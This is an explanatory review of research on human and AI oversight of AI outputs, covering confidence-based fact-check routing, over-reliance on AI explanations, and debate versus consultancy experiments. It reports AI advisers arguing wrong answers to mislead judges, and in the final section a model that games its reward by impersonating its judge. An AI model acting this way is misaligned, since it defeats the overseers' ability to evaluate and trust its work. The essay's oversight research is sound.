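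Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With web access, Sol classified 86.4% of statements correctly according to the database. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels, so its real accuracy is higher. The best division of labor between Sol and people would send 13.9% of statements to people but raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided everything after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

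### AI models that read explanations

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written explanations of a program's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and were also the judges in all five experiments, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

In the first experiment, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was. Their average confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.90 out of 5 when they had all the available help. That help included the explanation, the forecasting program's error statistics, and figures for how much each input contributed to the forecast. Adding the explanation to those numbers did not significantly raise confidence (p = 0.62).

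The second experiment better isolated the effect of the explanation, which raised the judges' confidence from 3.81 to 3.95 (p = 0.002) but did not significantly improve their accuracy. An explanation written for a different week raised confidence to 3.90. This increase was borderline (p = 0.051) and did not differ significantly from the increase with the real explanation. The judges may therefore have responded partly to the presence of an explanation, regardless of its content.

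Explanations harmed the judges' assessments more when the forecasts were based on corrupted data. The researchers changed the record of past consumption so that it was too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The judges recognized 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one. The explanations described the corrupted numbers accurately and made them sound sensible.

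### Searching the open web

Si and colleagues took their passages from Wikipedia, where volunteers remove many errors. On the open web, an evaluator also has to decide whether to trust a page. In *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates assess unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in less time. They soon opened new tabs to find out who was behind a site, while the historians and students often stayed on the page and judged it by its logo, web address or professional appearance.

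The publisher of a page controls how the page looks but has much less control over what others write about the organization. Reading those other sources therefore gives evidence that is harder to fake than the page's appearance. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study wanted to do something similar, and complained that they could not fully trust documents without knowing the source.

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024) found across five experiments that people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. When a false story is new, reliable outlets may not have covered it yet, so someone who searches for its headline may find mostly sites that repeat it. A fact-checker who looks up the publisher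 instead is more likely to find something useful, because the publisher usually has a record that predates the story.

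## Paid raters given nine versions of an AI fact-checking assistant

Agarwal and colleagues let an AI judge the statements on which its confidence was high and left the rest to people, who gained almost nothing from seeing the AI's probability. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind divided the work the same way but tested more informative kinds of help. Nine groups of paid raters each saw a different version of an AI fact-check, and a tenth group worked without one.

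The 1,918 test sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The paper's sample sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, states that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority label counted as the right answer.

### How the assistant worked

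The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. To check a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, it went through five steps:

1. It split the sentence into claims: that strawberries contain vitamin C, and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs each day.
2. It searched the web until it had enough material on each claim.
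3. It picked out the most useful quotations, which a program compared word for word with the search results.
4. It explained what the quotations implied for each claim. Here, 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg of vitamin C, and an adult needs 40 mg a day.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, which was accurate only if every claim was.

The assistant could reach different verdicts on different runs, so the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence. They discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average, and took the majority verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of runs that agreed with it:

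$$c = \frac{\text{runs that gave the majority verdict}}{\text{all usable runs}}$$

If 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Overall, this confidence matched the assistant's accuracy fairly well. But it measures only how much the runs agree, so a mistake that the assistant makes every time gets a confidence of 1.

### Routing by confidence

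In the first wave of the study, 475 people from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, checked the sentences without the assistant but could search the web. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Five or six people rated each sentence, and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%). The assistant was right 87.7% of the time, so replacing it with people would have lowered accuracy.

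Jain and colleagues instead used people's verdicts only where the assistant's confidence was 0.62 or lower, which was the case for 280 sentences. On these, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of raters 71.3%. The gain from this routing is the share of sentences that go to people, multiplied by people's advantage on those sentences:

$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

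Overall accuracy therefore rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, a statistically significant improvement. The 89.3% is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on the same sentences. But a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the assistant alone, so the gain did not depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

The published figures imply that the assistant gave about 236 wrong verdicts, 111 on sentences where it was uncertain and 125 on sentences where it was confident. Routing leaves those 125 errors unexamined, so even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%.

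### What each group saw

For the next wave, the researchers split the raters into ten non-overlapping groups averaging 72 people each. Everyone could still search the web. The table lists what each of the nine assisted groups saw and how its accuracy on the 280 sentences compared with the unassisted group's. "Higher" and "lower" mean statistically significant differences.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
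|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Search results and quotations | Higher | No clear difference |
| Search results, quotations and reasoning | Higher | No clear difference |
| The same, with the AI's confidence | Higher | No clear difference |
| Overall verdict | Higher | No clear difference |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Higher | Lower |
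| The same, with the AI's confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Two full fact-checks with opposite verdicts | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Only search results with selected quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, to 73.3%, compared with 67.3% for the unassisted group (p = 0.023). One chart's caption gives the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the paper's other results. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results that lacked selected quotations, so picking out the relevant lines seems to have mattered more than supplying more pages.

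This is modest evidence that quotations help. The paper reports no correction for testing nine versions. If none of them worked, and the nine tests were independent, there would still be a nearly one in five chance of at least one p value as low as 0.023. The version with quotations did significantly better than the two-sided version and the verdict with a confidence score, but it did not differ significantly from the other six.

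The comparison is also demanding because the unassisted raters could look for the same material themselves. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people without help saw only the claim, so retrieved passages had more to add. Raters also took longer per sentence with each of the nine versions than without help.

### Right verdicts and wrong ones

When the assistant's verdict was right, quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with quotations and 61.5% without help, which was not a significant difference.

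Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did better still when the assistant was right, at 86%. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies that they were right about 45% of the time when the assistant was wrong. They over-relied on the assistant even though the researchers had warned everyone that it could be misleading. Raters who saw a confidence score along with the reasoning and verdicts were 84% accurate when the assistant was right, but they still did significantly worse than the unassisted group when it was wrong.

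Hiding the verdict may not be enough to prevent this. Raters who saw reasoning without a verdict also did slightly worse than the unassisted group on sentences the assistant got wrong, though the difference was not significant. The reasoning explains whether each claim is accurate, so raters can easily infer the verdict.

As in Si and colleagues' comparison of explanations and passages, the better version depends on $q$, the share of verdicts that are right. At the accuracies above, reasoning and verdicts would beat quotations when

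$$0.86q + 0.45(1-q) > 0.79q + 0.64(1-q)$$

or when $q$ is above about 0.73. The assistant was right on 87.7% of all sentences but on only 60.5% of those that routing sends to people. Routing by confidence selects the sentences on which the assistant's verdict is least reliable, and on those sentences evidence is the better kind of help.

The assistant can reach a wrong verdict from sound evidence. If it found the right passage but misread it, a rater who saw only the passage could do better than the assistant. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by the final verdict and did not assess the quotations separately, so their result doesn't show that people would cope with false or one-sided quotations.

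The two-sided version had the lowest overall accuracy, at 64.9%, but this was not significantly lower than the unassisted group's. Raters may have ignored it because it contained twice as much text as the next longest version. The researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides. This was a weak test of debate. Other experimenters have run debates over several rounds, with advisers who can answer each other.

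### The combined system

The groups in this wave were too small for majority votes, so Jain and colleagues gave search results and quotations to another 264 people. The majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using their verdicts for those sentences and the assistant's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help.

This two-point difference probably overstates the value of the quotations. The 89.3% came from the first wave, while anyone from the earlier waves could join the group that saw quotations, so many in that group may have been more practiced at the task. The researchers made a fair comparison in a later wave, using equally practiced raters with and without help.

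### More practiced raters

In the later wave, four groups with an average of 471 people rated the whole set of sentences. One group had no help, one saw search results and quotations, one saw the fact-check with its reasoning and verdicts, and one saw the same fact-check with a confidence score.

| | Earlier waves | Later wave |
|---|---|---|
| Individual raters without help, all sentences | 75.1% | 82.7% |
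| Individual raters without help, the 280 uncertain sentences | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Combined system, raters without help | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Combined system, raters with search results and quotations | 91.3% | 90.5% |

Without help, the practiced raters were much more accurate than the raters in the earlier waves, and quotations no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy. Seeing reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score together lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Without the confidence score, the drop was not significant. The combined system scored 88.9% when raters saw the version with the confidence score and 89.3% when they saw the one without it, both slightly lower than its score with unassisted raters.

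The later wave had only 3.6 ratings per sentence, which makes majority votes less accurate, so its combined scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 91.3%. The groups within that wave had similar experience and worked at the same time, so the difference between 90.3% and 90.5% is a better estimate of what quotations add for practiced raters. Routing beat the assistant alone in both waves, but quotations showed a benefit only among less practiced raters.

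Practice may not be the only reason raters improved. Good raters may have been more likely to return, and some raters had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks in the meantime.

Extra pay may also have reduced the benefit of quotations. In a side experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy. Without help, raters offered this bonus were 67.1% accurate on sentences the assistant got wrong, compared with 61.4% for those not offered it. Their overall accuracy was 68.9%, and raters offered the bonus who also saw quotations did not do significantly better, at 72.4%. The assistant's reasoning and verdicts still misled raters offered the bonus, although larger rewards had reduced over-reliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments.

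### Routing on other tasks

Routing works only if the AI's confidence distinguishes its errors from its correct answers, which is called discrimination. Rishub Jain, one of the two lead researchers at DeepMind, has since directed two projects that tested this on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from more than 420 people to questions ranging from graduate-level science to whether an AI was behaving deceptively. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% correctly, and the best routing rule raised this to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably.

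GPT-5-mini's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong. On the questions about deception, its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance (AUC about 0.5). People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have beaten the model alone by at most 8.9 percentage points.

Routing could have gained more in the other project. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gathered judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a plan by an AI agent was dangerous. Majorities of three unassisted raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect router, which picks the correct source whenever there is one, would have scored 78.0%.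 The researchers tried 260 set-ups, which differed in the questions, the measure of confidence and the help raters had. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test questions in each set-up, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

Shi and colleagues could make the models' stated probabilities better calibrated by rescaling them, but this did not necessarily make the probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A router needs that separation to choose between two answers.

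Two kinds of help also made raters worse at catching the models' errors. One group saw Sonnet's three most likely answers with reasons. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the majority was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters. Another group worked through smaller questions, most of which Google's Gemini had already answered for them. On questions that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help. These gaps may partly reflect differences between the people in each group, because the study's records do not show that raters were assigned at random. The project did not test quotations without an answer, so it neither confirms nor refutes the DeepMind result.

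### What the raters' confidence adds

In the DeepMind study, raters stated their confidence after each sentence on a four-point scale, but Jain and colleagues did not analyze these ratings. They conclude that quotations best "calibrated" reliance, meaning that raters' accuracy rose when the assistant was right and did not fall when it was wrong. The study doesn't show whether quotations helped raters know which of their own judgments to doubt. Si and colleagues' results suggest some caution, since people given retrieved passages were more confident than people given explanations, even when they were wrong.

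Misplaced confidence matters more in a routed system, because the router may choose answers based on confidence. Shi and colleagues found that raters who worked through the smaller questions reported higher confidence than unassisted raters, so a rule that picked the more confident source chose the assisted raters' answers more often. The combined answers were no more accurate than those with unassisted raters, scoring 0.5 points lower (confidence interval −1.7 to 0.6).

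### Human-AI teams in general

The DeepMind system's advantage over both people and AI is unusual. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

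The outcome depended strongly on which partner was better. The team usually beat both partners when people outperformed the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI outperformed people (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which people got the same kind of AI advice on two tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

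Routing takes advantage of this pattern. Across all 1,918 sentences, the DeepMind assistant was better than its raters, and even raters with help did not beat it when rating every sentence. People were better on the 280 uncertain sentences, so their judgment could improve the results there. Very few of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made every final decision after seeing the AI's input.

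Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to the teams in the 2024 analysis, but an average near zero does not mean that people ignored them. The DeepMind raters who saw reasoning and verdicts also ended up close to the unassisted group overall, because large gains on some sentences offset large losses on others.

The size of the teams' disadvantage is less settled. Recchia and colleagues point out that the disadvantage disappears when the 2024 analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. It reappeared when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on generative AI from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Teams that divided the work tended to do better, as the DeepMind result would suggest. However, the same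 researchers ran both analyses, and in the 2026 one, AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, while humans checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that such averages are too pessimistic because most experiments give people no chance to learn. Only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis reported experiments that gave participants the right answers as they went along. Teams did worse than the better partner alone when people got explanations without this feedback (−0.31). They tended to do better when people got both (0.30), although the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). No experiment varied feedback alone, so other differences between the experiments could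 explain the gap.

This seems to conflict with the later wave at DeepMind, in which practiced raters did worse when they saw reasoning, verdicts and confidence. But the only feedback Jain and colleagues describe is on a short comprehension quiz before the task. The raters may have learned to find facts on the web by checking dozens of sentences, without learning which of the assistant's verdicts had been wrong.

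## Questions about a text that only the advisers can read

The raters at DeepMind could search the web for anything the assistant had left out. Researchers who study *debate* and *consultancy* usually don't give judges that option. They ask a judge a question about a long story that only the advisers can read. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers, one of which is right. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

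In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one, so that a judge who knew less than either adviser could still tell who was right. Most tests of this idea use QuALITY, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge hardly helps the judge.

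Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let each debater write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters copied from the story. Their software highlighted the copied words so that the judge knew they were genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could question the advisers, ask for another round or stop. The judge's score was

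$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

where $p$ is the final probability given to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who gives the right answer 99% scores almost 0, and one who gives the wrong answer 99% scores below −6, so bluffing is expensive.

### A debate about a spy story

One debate concerned *The Cool War*, in which a Russian spy named Pashkov has orders to change places with an American colonel. The advisers disagreed about why Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. One argued that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the other that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge initially gave each answer a 50% probability.

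The first adviser quoted a report that two Cuban agents arrested with a cache of arms had blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. The second quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge overlooked the arms in the first quotation, moved to 70% for the second answer, and asked whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov.

The first adviser quoted Pashkov answering "Short and fat" when asked for a hospital-gown size. The second quoted more friendly talk from the arms sale. The judge admitted the earlier slip, moved to 60% for the scapegoat answer, and asked how Pashkov had framed anyone. The first adviser then quoted Pashkov leaving an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and a later passage in which someone reports finding it. The second adviser's last quotation even included the invoice going into Pashkov's pocket. The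 judge noticed that the first adviser's evidence all came later in the story and that the second had not contested it, and finished at 99% for the scapegoat answer, which was right.

Michael and colleagues chose this example because debate worked in it. In a consultancy on the same question, the only adviser argued for the wrong answer, using the same line about disturbances. That adviser had no reason to mention the invoice in the stolen car, and the judge did not reach the right answer.

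### Written arguments, 2022

The earliest experiments with these stories found no benefit from arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers and to choose supporting quotations. Writers earned a bonus five times as large when a judge accepted a wrong answer as when a judge accepted a right one. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who could see the whole story but had only 90 seconds per question, which was too short to read it.

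Depending on the type of question, these judges were right 63% to 70% of the time with the story alone and 72% to 74% when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments to the quotations did not improve their accuracy, which was then 68% to 72%. Judges were also about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested whether the arguments would help if each was answered by a counter-argument. It gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes with the story. Judges who saw the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Judges who saw only the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically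 significant, but those who read arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. The disadvantage disappeared when the researchers changed the payments so that judges would earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure.

### Skilled human debaters, 2023

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judges, let them ask questions, and let debates run as long as the judge wanted. Their 19 participants, who took turns as advisers and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. GPT-4 replaced the human advisers in some sessions.

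| Advisers | Sessions | Judges right | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

The calibration error is the average gap between judges' stated confidence and how often they were right. Human debate did best on every measure, and its ten-point lead in accuracy over human consultancy was significant (p = 0.04). The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy partway through and the participants changed over the months.

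Misplaced confidence can greatly lower a judge's score. Judges in human consultancies were right about three-quarters of the time, yet they scored worse than someone who answers 50% and stops. The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of this. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always claimed exactly 74% would have scored about −0.83 before the penalty. Judges of human debates were also overconfident, as they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

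Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If right and wrong consultants were equally common, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest consultants, slightly more often than in debates. So having an opponent helped when the first adviser was wrong and was mostly unnecessary otherwise. At these rates, judges would be more accurate with consultancy than with debate if the consultant were right more than about 86% of the time, provided judges behaved the same way.

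GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued alone for the right one. It also quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, which probably helps explain why debates between two copies of it were no better than consultancies.

Michael and colleagues also classified the judges' mistakes. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In the debates they got wrong, the most common problem (46%) was that the honest adviser did not use important evidence from the story. In 25% of these debates, the judge stopped after a single round, before either adviser could answer the other. The researchers blamed rhetoric and style for 8% of the mistakes in each format. These shares are rough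 because there were only about 25 mistakes in each format.

### Model debaters, and tasks with nothing hidden, 2024

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judges could not read. A program verified the debaters' quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and weaker AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, as Irving and colleagues had hoped, although the extra persuasiveness could equally have helped the debater defending the wrong answer.

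*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used only AI judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and image reasoning. On these tasks, the judge could see everything the debaters saw but was less capable. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than it did with hidden text. Debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

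### What a verified quotation lets the judge check

A verified quotation gives the judge a small piece of the source. The software guarantees that the words are in the story, but not that they are representative or mean what the adviser claims. Both advisers in the Pashkov debate quoted accurately. The judge also needed to know where each quotation appeared in the story, and the software showed this.

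Judges were less accurate in consultancies than in human debates, even though consultancies revealed more of the story (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%). In a consultancy, a single adviser chooses every line the judge sees, so an adviser defending a wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to find that passage.

### The novice and the two experts

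The philosopher Alvin Goldman described the judge's problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice hears two experts disagree about something the novice cannot assess directly. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their credentials
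- their interests and biases
- their track records

Many of the premises in experts' arguments are *esoteric*, Goldman's word for statements that only an expert can evaluate. A novice can't tell whether such premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman accepts this as indirect evidence that the first expert knows more, but warns that quick and polished replies may come from coaching or practice in debating.

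Skillful argument is evidence for an answer only if the person defending the right answer is more likely to argue skillfully than the person defending the wrong one. Michael and colleagues assigned the answers at random to people from the same pool, so a debater's general skill was no evidence that their answer was right. A judge could learn only from things that were easier to do when defending the right answer, such as finding a passage the opponent could not explain away.

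Agreement among experts also means little if they all copied the same authority, just as a repeated mistake about Osorno is not independent support. Goldman is more hopeful about track records, because an esoteric claim can become *exoteric*, or checkable by anybody. A novice who can't verify an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still look at the sky on the predicted day.

The experimenters removed most of these cues. Judges did not see who the advisers were until the session ended, could not ask other experts, and knew that both debaters wanted to win. The judges had only the arguments and the verified quotations to go on. A quotation works like the eclipse because it lets the judge check part of a claim about a hidden story.

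### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used COVID-19 instead of an invented story, so the judges already had opinions about the subject. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half who doubted that vaccines and masks work. These judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the advisers, who argued for three rounds and could cite web pages.

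| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Lower Brier scores are better, and a judge who always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored slightly worse than that before debate and slightly better after it. Consultancy made their scores much worse, because it left accuracy about the same while often raising confidence in wrong answers. The absolute scores may look worse than they should because judges rated their confidence in a true-or-false answer from 0 to 100, and someone who chose 30 probably meant "not very sure" rather than "probably wrong".

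Most of the harm came from consultants who were wrong and contradicted a judge who had been right. In 140 such sessions, about half of the judges gave up the right answer. When the consultant was right and the judge was wrong, 75% of judges changed their minds. Judges were therefore somewhat better at recognizing good advice than bad, but not by enough to make up for an adviser who was wrong half the time. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of judges with mainstream beliefs by about seven points and slightly raised that of skeptics. Debate raised accuracy in both groups by about seven points.

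However, the comparison is biased toward debate. All the debate judges had done consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues picked 51 of the original 68 partly because they engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher, but people chosen for careful reasoning may also respond better to advice.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by giving each person only one session. The sessions were on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser and no hidden source text. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancies, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while confidence rose.

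This is weaker evidence for debate than it seems. The 507 participants were spread over five conditions, and judging by the percentages, only about 92 were in this debate group. They started below chance, so accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had only made everyone guess again at random. The 95% confidence interval around 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 68%. In groups this small, a nine-point gap between the final scores of debate and consultancy could easily arise by chance.

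Another group read debates before discussing them with other people, and the debates alone raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. The increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes a real benefit more likely. When Carro and colleagues combined the two groups, 61.3% of answers after the debate were right. Among the 27.6% of answers given with at least 85 out of 100 confidence, 75.0% were right. Confidence after a debate therefore helped separate right answers from wrong ones, though confident people may have known more to begin with.

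### AI models as judges

AI judges did not reliably benefit from the same debates. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that was not quite significant. It also fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information. A debater could still persuade them to change a correct answer.

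They also told some AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 got 13.1% of answers right before the debate and 8.1% after. This is poor evidence about stubbornness, because they told the model both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges. GPT-4o matched people's accuracy after debates, at 69.8%, and reached 78.5% when it played the role of a particular participant and the debaters knew that person's beliefs. But judges playing these roles were instructed to treat evidence as verified if it came with a web address. The pages available to the debaters included misinformation by design, so "verified" meant much less than in the hidden-story experiments.

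Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a weak AI judge. The judge saw a programming problem or visual puzzle, along with a stronger model's solution. In consultancy, that model defended its own answer, so it never had to argue for something it thought was false. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why.

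Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. It raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points. Most of the gain came from rejecting bad solutions, and the false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. The judge also checked less itself once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarize the critic's objection without testing it. Later rounds made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but Elasky and colleagues offer an easy test to run in advance: whether the critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

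In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two advisers work together instead of competing. The advisers look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and either may adopt the other's answer. On expert-level exam questions, AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

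The drawback of that gain is that the judge nearly always accepts an answer the advisers agree on, so accuracy depends mainly on the advisers, as Jiang and colleagues' own analysis concludes. If both advisers settle on the same wrong answer, the judge sees no disagreement that might signal the error. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, whereas debate is meant for cases in which one of them may not be. As Goldman would point out, agreement between two similar models is also weak evidence, because they may share errors.

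### Better judgment or better evidence

Debate could help a judge by revealing new facts or by helping the judge weigh facts already in view. The experiments mostly support the first explanation. Quotations helped Parrish and colleagues' judges, but arguments did not. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the source, and Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the gains with hidden text come from retrieving evidence. Quotations also helped the DeepMind raters, while two opposing fact-checks did not.

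This explanation is consistent with the lower accuracy in consultancies that revealed more of the story, which shows only that the choice of evidence matters more than the amount. In the Pashkov debate, the decisive quotation was the invoice in the stolen car. It appeared because the judge asked how the framing had worked, and the arguments had helped the judge know what to ask for. Michael and colleagues had no group of judges who saw the debaters' quotations without their arguments, so we can't say how much of the ten-point advantage would have remained.

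Elasky and colleagues' results may partly reflect new evidence rather than better judgment. Although nothing was hidden from the judge, a good critic can supply a specific input on which the program fails. The judge still has to test the program on that input, and debate brought no benefit in the pairings where judges stopped checking. Carro and colleagues' human judges had no source to consult, but the debaters told them facts they didn't know. None of these experiments clearly shows that debate makes people better at assessing an argument when it contains nothing they can check.

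### Debate during training

Developers could also use debates to train a model, by rewarding it when it convinces the judge. This tests the judge more severely than a single debate does, because the model can gradually learn which misleading arguments the judge accepts. Training on human approval carries the same risk.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right, and its verdict determined the reward. In one setup, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a critic argued against the solution and earned more reward the less often the judge accepted it. The same model learned both to solve the problems and to criticize the solutions.

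Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, although its rewards kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

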